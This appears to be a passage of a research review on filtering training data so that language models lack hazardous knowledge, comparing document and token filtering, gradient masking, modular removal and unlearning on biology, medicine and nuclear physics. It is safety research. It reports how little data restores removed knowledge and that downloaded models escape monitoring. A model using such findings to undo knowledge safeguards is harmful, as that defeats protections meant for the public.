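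These results only partly support the idea that a better model will fill in its own gaps. In the chess experiments, models without the relevant training fell further behind models with it as both improved, but the missing skill also became easier to teach. As a filtered model improves, it could therefore fall further behind an unfiltered one on a withheld subject, while someone other than the developer could ​teach it that subject more easily.

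A physics-only corpus might do better than these experiments suggest, because it removes neighbouring subjects too. When Marosi and Antal also stopped training a chess model on related positions, where a careless move would expose the king, the benefit from the rest of its data fell by 63%. But their models were small, and they measured immediate predictions. They didn't test a strong model that could reason about a problem for hours.

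Models trained only on old text could eventually provide such a test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on writing from before 1931. Its corpus ends after Dirac's remark but more than thirty years before DFT, so researchers could check how much later chemistry it can derive. Existing models may be too weak for a failure to mean much. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a model with a 1900 cut-off scored 37% on easy school science questions and 24% on harder ones, where guessing would score about 25%. A success could also be misleading, because modern text can leak into a historical corpus. The models in that study mostly kept to their cut-off dates, but the study's test couldn't rule out leaks.

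### If a strong model can re-derive what was removed

Critics of filtering argue that a developer can't build a model that is both capable and ignorant of the removed material, because the reasoning that makes the model useful would also let it reconstruct that material.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who work on ways to separate dangerous knowledge inside a model, have replied to this objection. They consider a user who gives an advanced model a huge amount of virology, from which it works out something dangerous. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can monitor that material and step in before the model answers. The user also has to pay for the model to process millions of words that an unfiltered model wouldn't need. The researchers conclude that filtering is worthwhile even if a model can re-derive the missing knowledge.

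The reply is convincing for models that stay on the developer's computers. If the developer releases the model for anyone to download, nobody monitors the prompts, and the only remaining obstacle is the extra work of supplying the missing subject each time. A user may be able to avoid that work by training the model on the subject once.

Filtering still compares well with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model has already learned. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that supposedly deleted facts can resurface when a question requires several steps of reasoning, and are often easy to restore. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never been taught a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn it as models that had learned and then unlearned it.

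## Removing biology from Wikipedia with and without its neighbouring subjects

A model can learn some chemistry from condensed matter papers, and most other subjects also overlap with their neighbours. A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of one subject therefore has to decide whether to remove the neighbouring subjects too. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried both options with biology in *Beyond Data Filtering* and measured the drawbacks of each.

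### Two filters and three test sets

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens of text. The models are very small by current standards. Wikipedia's classifier scores every article on 64 topics, and the researchers labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million.

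The weak filter removed only articles labelled biology. The strong filter also removed chemistry, medicine and health, and earth and environment. A baseline model was trained on all the articles. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained more on the remaining articles.

The researchers set aside 5,000 articles per topic for testing and grouped them into three test sets: biology, the three related subjects, and general knowledge (culture, geography, and history and society). Every model's training data included physics articles, but none of the test sets did. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model gets worse at physics when chemistry and biology are removed from its training data.

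A filtered model could have a high loss on biology just because it assigns biological words a low overall probability. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues adjusted each model's overall probability for each token before measuring the loss. They also converted the losses into amounts of compute, because reducing loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than reducing it from 10 to 9. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form *ℓ* = *αC*^(−*β*), where *ℓ* is the loss and *C* the compute. The curve gives the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach a given loss.

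The compute ratio is the compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model, divided by the baseline's compute. A ratio of 1 means the filtered model does as well as the baseline, and 0.05 means an unfiltered model would match the filtered model with 5% of the baseline's compute.

| Test set | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Chemistry, medicine, earth and environment | 0.93 | 0.33 |
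| General knowledge | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The general knowledge ratios are above 1 because the filtered models trained more on those subjects than the baseline did.

### How much biology the neighbours taught

The weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, cut the biology ratio from 1 to 0.05. The strong filter, which removed three more subjects as well, cut it only slightly further, to 0.04. The published figures are rounded to whole percentages, so the true difference could be anything from almost zero to 0.02. The strong filter had a much larger effect on chemistry, medicine and the environment, cutting their ratio from 0.93 to 0.33.

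Even the weak filter made the model somewhat worse at the related subjects. The ratio fell to 0.93, although the filter left all their articles in place and the model trained on them slightly more than the baseline did. The baseline must have learned some chemistry and medicine from biology articles. Shilov and colleagues expect a filter with perfect labels to do more damage.

A developer would choose the weak filter based on these numbers, but the biology test may understate how much biology the model learned from the neighbouring articles. A model that knew no biology could still predict many of the words in a biology article because it would know English. Some of the remaining 0.04 or 0.05 therefore doesn't come from knowing biology, and the strong filter may have removed a larger share of the model's biology knowledge than the table suggests.

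The test also averages over all of biology. Wikipedia has very many short articles on individual species, so much of the test probably consists of Latin names and habitats. Medical articles wouldn't help a model predict those, but they could teach it a good deal about how viruses infect cells. A developer worried about biological hazards would care much more about that knowledge, but it would barely change the average.

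Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with military topics as the forget domain and history, biography and transport as the neighbours. The pattern was much the same, so it doesn't seem specific to biology.

### One label per article

Both filters depended on a single label per article, which discarded much information. Volunteer editors tag Wikipedia articles by subject, and the topic labels come from those tags. In *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia*, Johnson, Gerlach and Sáez-Trumper (2021) counted about 15.2 million topic labels on 6.0 million English articles, or 2.5 per article. Keeping only one per article would discard about 60% of them.

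The highest-scoring topic isn't necessarily the main one. Wikimedia's *Language agnostic link-based article topic*, which describes a related classifier with the same topics, explains that a score measures the classifier's confidence that a topic applies, not how relevant the topic is. Clear-cut topics, such as places and biographies, therefore tend to score higher. In its example, the article on the painter Frida Kahlo scores 0.86 for biography, 0.52 for North America and 0.48 for visual arts. A developer who removed visual arts articles using only the top label would keep this one.

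Similarly, an article about a biologist would probably count as biography, and one about a nature reserve as geography. Both would pass the strong filter with their biology intact. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, once used the highest score to choose articles for new editors, but concluded that this was unlikely to keep working because geography would score highest for most local subjects.

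The labels may also have been out of date, because the published code, safety-research's *Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM)*, takes article topics from a file dated August 2020. Any biology that editors added to an article later couldn't affect its label.

A developer could avoid much of this by removing every article whose biology score passes a threshold, even if its top label is another subject. This would remove more biology, but also more material on other subjects. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole articles could reduce that loss.

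### Confining biology to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues' main proposal was a different method, selective gradient masking (SGTM). It keeps the biology articles in the training data, but is meant to confine what the model learns from them to a small set of weights that the developer deletes afterwards.

Each of the model's 16 layers has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and 4,096 hidden units, which process it further. The researchers reserved one head and 64 units in each layer for biology. Training then worked as follows:

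- Articles labelled biology changed only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights were switched off, so the model learned to manage without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model in the usual way.
- After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

Suppose an article about antibiotics is labelled medicine but explains how bacteria build their cell walls. Under the weak filter, the model learns this biology. Under SGTM, the article can usually change any weight. But the model already relies on the reserved weights to predict text about bacteria, so the article changes those weights most. Deleting them then removes much of what the model learned about bacteria from the article.

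The researchers tested this explanation on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forget domain. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens (0.7% of the unlabelled amount). If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The share that leaked fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

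An earlier version of the method needed even fewer labels. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) sent only 20 words related to virology to the removable part of a model. After the researchers deleted that part and retrained the model on some virology text, its loss had still risen by 0.182 on text about biological hazards, compared with 0.032 on ordinary educational web pages. The loss on the hazard text rose even when they left the 20 words out of the calculation.

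SGTM damaged more of the knowledge it was meant to keep on Wikipedia, where biology is much harder to separate from medicine than Spanish is from English. Its compute ratio was 0.01 for biology, 0.62 for related subjects and 0.95 for general knowledge. It removed more biology than the strong filter did and preserved nearly twice as much of the related subjects. However, the weak filter preserved far more of those subjects, with a ratio of 0.93. The 0.01 is an extrapolation, because the smallest model used to fit the curve had about 2% of the baseline's compute.

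In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied why removing one subject from a model damages its knowledge of others. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia data and varied how much of the training used SGTM. More SGTM made a model's internal representations of biology more distinct from those of other subjects. They then kept all the weights and applied three standard unlearning methods. When the models had forgotten the same amount of biology, those with the most distinct biology representations had lost about a quarter as much general knowledge as the model with the least distinct ones under two of the methods, but the difference was much smaller under the third.

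Wybitul and colleagues also found that articles on chemistry, medicine and the environment drifted away from the general articles during training, even though SGTM treated both groups identically. They suspect that the articles on these neighbouring subjects contain unlabelled biology. If so, those articles contain more biology than the small gap between 0.05 and 0.04 suggests.

### How fast the models relearned biology

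Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched the baseline's. This took about 325 steps for the weakly filtered model and 350 for both the strongly filtered model and the SGTM model. A model trained normally and then made to unlearn biology with a standard method needed only 50 steps.

All of these counts are multiples of 25, so the gap between 325 and 350 may only reflect the interval between measurements. Such a small gap suggests that the neighbouring articles did not help the weakly filtered model much in relearning biology as a whole. Relearning took 85–92 million tokens of biology, close to two thirds of all the biology in the original corpus, so neither filter had merely hidden the model's knowledge of the subject.

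This result doesn't show that the neighbouring subjects are harmless. To match the baseline, a model had to relearn biology in general, including many facts found only in biology articles. Someone who wanted to teach it about a single pathogen would need much less text, and what it had already learned from medical articles might reduce that amount by a larger proportion. The models were also too small for useful tests of dangerous knowledge, so the experiment measured only how well they predict text.

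The SGTM model took 350 steps to relearn biology partly because it was a weaker model overall. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier versions of the filtered models that had about the same general knowledge, the SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one.

### The same design in physics

The experiment neither removed physics nor tested it, so applying its results to a physics-only model is an inference. Suppose a developer wants to keep the physics in a large collection of scientific papers but exclude biology and chemistry. Biological physics, medical physics and soft matter would correspond to medicine in the Wikipedia experiment, and chemical physics and materials science would correspond to chemistry. A weak filter would remove only the papers labelled biology or chemistry, while a strong filter would also remove these border subjects.

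If the Wikipedia pattern held, the strong filter would badly damage the model's knowledge of soft matter and materials while removing only a little more biology and chemistry. The damage seems likely, but the filter would probably remove a good deal more of the unwanted knowledge than it did on Wikipedia, because physics' border subjects are closer to what the developer wants to exclude. A Wikipedia article on a chemical element may not mention living things at all, whereas a biological physics paper is about them by definition, and many chemical physics papers use the same calculations that chemists do.

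Forcing one label on each document would also cause more trouble in physics. A paper on the forces inside a dividing cell might score 0.70 for physics and 0.65 for biology. It would count as physics, and all its biology would enter the corpus. A similar paper with the two scores swapped would be dropped, along with its mechanics. The developer should keep the lower scores, because without them nothing shows that each paper nearly got the other label. They can serve the same purpose as arXiv's cross-lists.

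SGTM could help with the biophysics papers. The developer would send clear cases of biology to the removable weights and leave the biophysics papers unlabelled, hoping that much of their biology would end up there too. But this means deliberately training on biology, and a complete model would exist until someone deleted those weights. Apart from the Spanish stories, SGTM has been tried only on forget domains much smaller than the retain domain. For a physics-only model, the forget domain is nearly everything, so a small set of reserved weights would probably not be enough.

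Methods that expose shared knowledge in this way don't determine which subject it belongs to. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a related method that puts dangerous knowledge in removable modules. In its account of that work, Anthropic warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Density functional theory is a likely example.

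## Removing medicine while keeping biology, document by document and token by token

The Wikipedia filters gave each article a single subject and kept or dropped it whole. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford reported an attempt to train models that know biology but not medicine, in which they compared dropping whole documents with removing individual tokens.

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The models they could afford to train would have been too weak to show dangerous abilities, with or without filtering, but even a fairly small model can learn some medicine. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. When trained on a more general collection, even the largest models did badly on medical tests, so filtering would have had little medical ability to remove.

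### Where medicine ends

Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the exams they planned to use as tests, and focused on information that would be useful in a clinic. Their lists put some close neighbours on opposite sides of the line:

| Medicine | Not medicine |
|---|---|
| Virology, immunology and disease | Public health and epidemiology |
| Neurology | Psychiatry and psychology |
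| Medical genetics | Other genetics and biochemistry |
| Medical devices and procedures | Cosmetic surgery |
| The medical and drug industries | Healthcare policy and education |

These boundaries are hard to apply. A study of how to distribute two vaccines in an epidemic involves immunology, which counts as medicine, and epidemiology, which doesn't. One of the paper's labeled examples is a study of this kind. A page on antidepressants could fall under the drug industry or psychiatry.

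Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, a November follow-up that adds a second defence on top of filtering, used nearly the same definition. They had a language model sort documents into medicine, veterinary medicine, molecular biology, organismal biology and "other", and told it to go by a document's subject, not its vocabulary. They then compared its choices with 300 documents they had labelled by hand, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

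F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model scored 0.89 out of a possible 1. Even with a written definition and a majority vote over five attempts, its answers differed from the researchers' on some documents.

### Labelling every token

Nobody had a large supply of text with each token marked as medical or not, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. The labelling worked as follows:

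- A language model wrote a short description of each of about 16,000 features in Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters.
- Another model picked out the medical descriptions. After the researchers dropped features whose descriptions fitted poorly, 600 remained.
- A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above their average).
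- The label then spread to adjacent tokens that activated at least one medical feature, until nothing changed.

Because of the last step, the filter can catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only the word "catheter".

This procedure took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a classifier that needs less compute on the results. The classifier combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides of a token help determine its meaning. For example, "virus" may belong to medicine or computer security, and "plasma" in a physics corpus may mean part of the blood or an ionised gas. The classifier's F1 was 0.894 on web pages.

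They then either kept the medical tokens as context only (loss masking) or blanked them out (removal). In the sentence "The sensor detects sickle cell disease in seconds," masking lets the model use the name of the disease when it predicts "in seconds", while removal replaces the name with blanks.

### What the models lost

Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical articles, biology preprints, and a general set of papers from arXiv and a philosophy archive. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss, and divided the filtered model's training compute by that estimate. This ratio, the compute slowdown, was about 30 for the largest models with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

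The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Matching an unfiltered model of the same size would take more than 7,000 times the compute, because filtering also made medical loss fall more slowly as compute grew. If loss falls with compute *C* as *C*^(−*α*) without the filter and as *C*^(−*β*) with it, the factor is 7,000^(*α*/*β*). For example, if *α*/*β* = 1.2, the factor would be about 41,000.

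A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a compute ratio of about 0.03, close to the 0.05 that Shilov and colleagues got by dropping biology articles from Wikipedia. Dropping documents therefore had a similar effect in both experiments, even though the subjects and corpora differed.

The 7,000 figure probably overstates the model's ignorance. Neither token treatment trains a model to produce medical words, so the model may give them a low probability even when it has learned something about them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this makes loss a somewhat unfair measure, and they also gave the largest models exams.

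Models trained with either document or token filtering scored about as well as guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US licensing exam, although token filtering lowered scores further on the US questions. The researchers found no noticeable loss in other sciences or in non-science subjects, and only a slight drop in biology with token filtering. But exams are a coarse measure for models of this size. Smaller models did so badly even without filtering that their scores couldn't be used to measure its effect, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest loss of biology.

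Written answers showed a clearer difference between the methods. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model correctly said it comes from contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking answered, "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute to the development of botulism." Across a large set of health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times less common.

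Filtering has to start early. When the researchers began filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective. A developer therefore can't get most of the benefit by training on general text and switching to physics near the end.

They also tested whether a filtered model could learn to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal declined these twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. In a separate test, token-filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A physics-only model might similarly learn to decline everything outside physics, but struggle to decline biology questions while answering chemistry questions.

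### Why a few sentences matter

Part of the motivation for filtering tokens came from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues removed non-English pages from its 40-gigabyte corpus (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in what remained, or one part in 4,000. Researchers normally used about 500 times as much French to train translation systems without paired examples.

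GPT-2 could still translate some French into English. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. That beat several systems built for the task but was far below the best system's 33.5. From English into French, it scored only 5. It had learned its French from fragments in English pages, many of which included a translation, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile [I'm not a fool]".

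FineWeb-Edu has a lot of medicine in fragments too. According to Rathi and Radford's classifier, only 23% of its documents contain no medical tokens, 40% are up to a tenth medical, and 37% are more than that. A document filter will mostly leave in the medicine in the middle group. The document filter also removes non-medical text, since only half of the tokens in the 18% of documents it flagged were medical.

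Marosi and Antal's experiments suggest that token filtering beats document filtering mostly because it leaves fewer fragments of the unwanted material in the training data. They compared removing every chess game that contained a check with removing only the replies to check, and adjusted both filters to leave the same share of replies. With the leftovers equal, the size of the cut made little difference, and removing whole games delayed learning to answer checks 78–87% as much as removing only the replies did.

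Their results also show why leftovers matter more to a better model. Let *f* be the share of a skill's own examples that a filter leaves in, and *τ* the amount that the rest of the corpus teaches, relative to those examples. At the same general level of progress, the filtered model's odds of a legal reply to check were the fully trained model's odds multiplied by

(*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*)

As the models improved, *τ* fell from about 0.155 to 0.0145:

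| | Nothing left in (*f* = 0) | 3% left in (*f* = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 13% | 16% |
| Stronger model | 1.4% | 4.4% |

The 3% hardly matters for the weaker model, which learns much more from the rest of the corpus, but it triples the odds for the stronger one. The formula worked well for chess and for recalling capital cities, but less well for several other skills. Falling *τ* would also explain why the slowdowns Rathi and Radford reported grew with model size.

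Physics papers contain similar fragments. A paper on how stiff particles clog a narrow channel may open by explaining sickle cell disease, in which red blood cells stiffen and block small vessels. Like the translated French phrases, this explanation is written for readers who don't know the subject, so a model could learn more from it than from a passing mention. If one physics paper in 50 has such a passage, and it takes up 2% of the paper, explanations of disease would make up 0.04% of the corpus. That is a larger share than French had in GPT-2's training data, which was 0.025%. A token filter could remove the explanation of sickle cell disease and keep the fluid mechanics.

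Text about medical devices is harder to filter. A paper on superconducting magnets may explain how an MRI scanner works: a strong magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei in the body, a radio pulse tips them, and the signal they give off as they recover depends on the tissue around them. Medical devices count as medicine under Rathi and Radford's definition, but every step of this explanation is physics. Filtering by token instead of by document doesn't help here, because the same words belong to both subjects.

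### Thresholds and bad labels

To study the trade-off between removing medicine and keeping biology, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora after filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Filtering out more tokens generally raised both medical and biology loss. At any given medical loss, token filtering left biology loss lower than document filtering did.

Harsh filters looked better as models grew. The researchers think this is because such a filter removes nearly all the medicine but only most of the biology, and a large enough model can learn biology from what is left. However, every harsh filter made the models somewhat worse at everything. This is a bigger problem for a physics-only model, because the web has little physics to spare.

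They then spoiled the labels on purpose by flipping some at random. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping one label in ten raises this to about 19%:

0.89 × 0.1 + 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.188

The first few extra errors reduced the slowdown the most. A lower threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but only with larger models and more compute.

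More encouragingly, a token classifier trained on labels for whole documents or sentences was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels outperformed the weak one, but strong document classifiers trained the same way did worse than the weak classifiers that supplied their labels.

For physics, this means a developer could probably start from arXiv categories or OpenAlex topics and still train a useful token classifier. But I expect the random-error results to be a poor guide to physics labels, because the errors in those labels aren't random.

 

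Randomly flipped labels let through a little of every medical topic, while a labelling scheme that counts chemical physics as physics lets through almost all of that topic. Lowering the threshold won't remove those papers if the classifier has learned to score them as certainly physics.

### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, trains a model on a filtered corpus but also uses some of the medical documents that were filtered out. After every 50 ordinary steps, it takes one step on these documents in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Glarou and Jaggi call this suppression.

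Classifier errors affect filtering and suppression differently. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it as usual, and suppression counteracts this only to the extent that its effects generalize beyond the documents it uses. If the classifier wrongly flags a biology document, filtering only removes it from the training data, but suppression trains the model to perform badly on its contents.

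They therefore set a low threshold for filtering and a high one for suppression. Their reported precision and recall imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 documents, of which about 91 are medical, if all documents are the same length:

| Threshold | Selected | Medical | Not medical | Medical documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, for suppression | 50 | 47 | 3 | 44 |
| Best F1 | 107 | 77 | 30 | 14 |
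| Low, for filtering | 200 | 90 | 110 | 1 |

The filter catches 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it discards isn't medical. Using the same list for suppression would have trained the model against 110 harmless documents instead of 3.

They also reran token filtering. The table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct exam answers in models with about a billion parameters, and how much medical text it took to bring the model's loss on medical articles back to the unfiltered level:

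| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Every method hurt performance on biology, and removing tokens did more than twice as much damage as filtering documents. The damage looks worse than the slight drop Rathi and Radford found, partly because loss picks up changes that exam scores miss. Glarou and Jaggi also hid 20% of all tokens at this size, whereas the threshold with the best F1 would have hidden 9.2%.

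Relearning medicine was 20 times slower with suppression than with filtering alone, and the additional loss of biology knowledge was fairly small. But relearning still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's training data and perhaps the length of a few hundred journal articles, so anyone with the model's weights could undo the suppression with little data. The researchers didn't vary the classifier's quality, so nobody yet knows how quickly the method gets worse as the labels do.

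### From medicine to chemistry

Medicine and biology overlap, but they differ in vocabulary and purpose. Words such as "diagnosis", "dosage" and "catheter" are common in medicine and rare in most of biology, and if medicine is defined by usefulness in a clinic, a labeller can check whether a text meets that definition. Chemical physics and chemistry may share both vocabulary and purpose. A physicist and a chemist studying the same reaction will both write about activation energies and may both want to know how fast the reaction goes.

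The autoencoder method needs features that respond to the unwanted subject but not to its neighbour. Rathi and Radford got better features from the later layers of Gemma 2, and suspect that the model separates medicine from biology more clearly there. A model may not separate chemical physics from chemistry at any layer, in which case the labelling could fail before any filtering starts.

Even in Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments, suppression hurt performance more on biology preprints close to medicine, such as those in immunology and neuroscience, than on the rest. Wybitul and colleagues' unlearning results also suggest that removing a subject does more harm when it is entangled with knowledge the model should keep, although their training method may have changed other things about the models.

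Token filtering therefore looks most useful for a physics-only model as a second pass. The developer would first select physics documents, then hide the passages on disease, patients or organisms, where the vocabulary changes with the subject. Token filtering would be much less effective on the chemistry in condensed matter and chemical physics papers. A developer could measure the difference by repeating the experiment with chemistry as the forget domain and chemical physics as the retain domain. Rathi and Radford's results don't show this, because their tests grouped physics with other arXiv papers and with exam questions on other sciences.

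## Nuclear physics, removed as a field or as a weapons hazard

Unlike the subjects removed in the Wikipedia and medicine experiments, nuclear physics is part of physics, so even a perfect physics allowlist would keep it, including any material relevant to weapons. To exclude that material, a developer could remove the whole field, which would also remove research on neutron stars, reactors and medical isotopes, or remove only text that might help someone make a weapon. Researchers have tested both approaches, but on different models and with different tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

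### How GRAM removes a field

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It builds on selective gradient masking, which confined biology knowledge to a few weights that the researchers then deleted. GRAM gives each unwanted subject its own removable module, so a developer can train one model and decide afterwards which subjects to delete.

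Every layer of a language model has a block of neurons that processes each token, and GRAM adds a small group of neurons to that block for each subject. The main experiment used a model with about 800 million parameters and 24 layers. Each layer had 6,400 ordinary neurons, and each module added 640 more. There were four modules, for nuclear physics, virology, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. What the model updated depended on the label of the text it was reading:

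- On general text, the ordinary weights always learned. One randomly chosen module also ran a fifth of the time, so that the ordinary weights got used to working alongside the modules.
- On nuclear text, the nuclear module always ran and learned, while the ordinary weights learned only half the time. The other three subjects worked the same way.

Preventing the ordinary weights from learning any nuclear physics can also weaken the model on topics it is supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues varied this setting on small models trained on children's stories. When the ordinary weights learned nothing from the labelled topics, the compute ratio was 0.69 on deleted topics and 0.88 on topics the model was supposed to keep. When they learned from all of the labelled text, the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04. Letting them learn from the labelled text half the time is a compromise between the two settings.

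The main attraction of GRAM is that it needs only one training run. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, whereas filtering needs a new run for each combination. GRAM is still a research method. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will, according to the company's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

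### What counted as nuclear physics

Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets instead of individual documents:

| Training text | Tokens | Share | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 13.4 billion | 83.2% | General |
| Code, except Lisp | 2.4 billion | 14.9% | General |
| General arXiv papers | 160 million | 1.0% | General |
| Nuclear physics papers | 40 million | 0.25% | Removable |
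| Virology papers | 40 million | 0.25% | Removable |
| Cybersecurity papers | 40 million | 0.25% | Removable |
| Lisp code | 40 million | 0.25% | Removable |

The nuclear papers came from arXiv and from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's repository. OSTI holds a lot of nuclear research, but also a lot of other work that the department funded. *NukeLM* (2021) describes a language model trained on 1.5 million OSTI abstracts. Its developers also trained it to distinguish papers on the nuclear fuel cycle from other papers, which is useful only in a mixed collection. A developer who labelled everything in OSTI as nuclear would therefore also remove some chemistry and materials science.

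The paper's data appendix lists three arXiv categories for cybersecurity: Cryptography and Security, Networking and Internet Architecture, and Operating Systems. For nuclear physics, it lists only the two sources. arXiv's Nuclear Theory and Nuclear Experiment archives would be the obvious choice, but Roland and colleagues don't confirm in the appendix that they used them, so another developer couldn't reproduce the boundary exactly.

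The general arXiv papers were a control. Without them, a model trained on nuclear papers might predict such papers better just because it had seen how scientific papers lay out equations and references. Roland and colleagues sampled the general papers uniformly, which would normally bring in particle physics, astrophysics and plasma physics, and could easily include a paper on how colliding neutron stars create heavy elements.

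The web pages probably matter more. The labels applied to whole datasets, so a web page explaining fission counted as general text. If one web token in 1,000 was about nuclear physics, the general text contained 13.4 million such tokens, a third as many as the nuclear papers did. The experiment therefore tests removing only nuclear research papers, rather than everything a model could read about the nucleus.

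### How much nuclear physics the model lost

Shilov and colleagues calculated their compute ratios by comparing unfiltered models of several sizes. Roland and colleagues used a single baseline of the same size as the model they were testing, trained on all the text. They measured the baseline's loss on each subject about 100 times during training, and fitted a curve to the results:

*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

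Here *L* is the loss after *s* training steps, and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are constants for that subject. Rearranging the formula gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss:

*s* = (*A*/*L*)^(1/*α*) − *s*₀

The compute ratio is the number of training steps the baseline takes to reach the tested model's loss, divided by the number it takes to reach its own final loss. A ratio of 0.65 means the baseline had matched the tested model's loss 65% of the way through its training.

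A small difference in loss can produce a large difference in this ratio. If *α* is 0.1 and *s*₀ is small enough to ignore, a model whose loss is 4.4% above the baseline's has a ratio of 1.044^(−10), or about 0.65. A model whose loss is 30% above the baseline's has a ratio of about 0.07.

The table compares GRAM with all four modules on and with only the virology module on:

| Subject | All modules on | Only virology on |
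|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Lisp | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Virology | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Deleting the Lisp module removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of Lisp, but deleting the nuclear module removed only about a third of its knowledge of nuclear physics by this measure. Lisp code looks unlike most other code, so the model learned little about it from the rest of the corpus. A nuclear physics paper is mostly ordinary English, standard mathematics and general physics, which the model could learn from other documents.

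Roland and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence from nuclear theory about how a nucleus changes shape before it splits. A model without nuclear training was much worse than the baseline at predicting specialist terms such as "fission", "scission" and "PES", but about as good on the remaining words. They chose the sentence as an illustration, so the pattern may not be general. If it is, a ratio averaged over every word understates how much specialist knowledge the model lost. "PES" is notable because it stands for potential energy surface, an idea that chemists also use.

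Ordinary filtering did about as well as GRAM at removing knowledge. These are averages over five versions of each model, one with no specialist subject and four with a single one:

| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Roland and colleagues report only averages for filtering, but filtering's ratio for nuclear physics was probably close to 0.65 too. When the models kept virology, both methods had an average ratio of 0.49 on the other three subjects.

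Filtering did worse than GRAM on the subjects it was meant to keep. Each filtered model trained on at most one specialist subject, while GRAM trained on all four, and Roland and colleagues think GRAM's kept subjects benefited from the others. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the margin of error on filtering's 0.82 was about 0.09. If the effect is real, a physics-only model might also learn physics less well because it never reads specialist papers from other fields.

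The nuclear result looks much weaker than the result from Wikipedia, where removing biology articles cut the compute ratio for biology to 0.05. Nuclear papers made up only 0.25% of this corpus, while biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia corpus. Much of even the baseline's ability to predict nuclear papers must therefore have come from other text, which the filtered model was also trained on. Nuclear physics should still be one of the easier fields to isolate, because the largest branches of physics rarely cite it.

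### What happened as the models grew

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text and kept the four specialist subjects at 1% of the amount of general text. The ratios below are averages for Lisp, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in models that kept virology:

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
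| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 |
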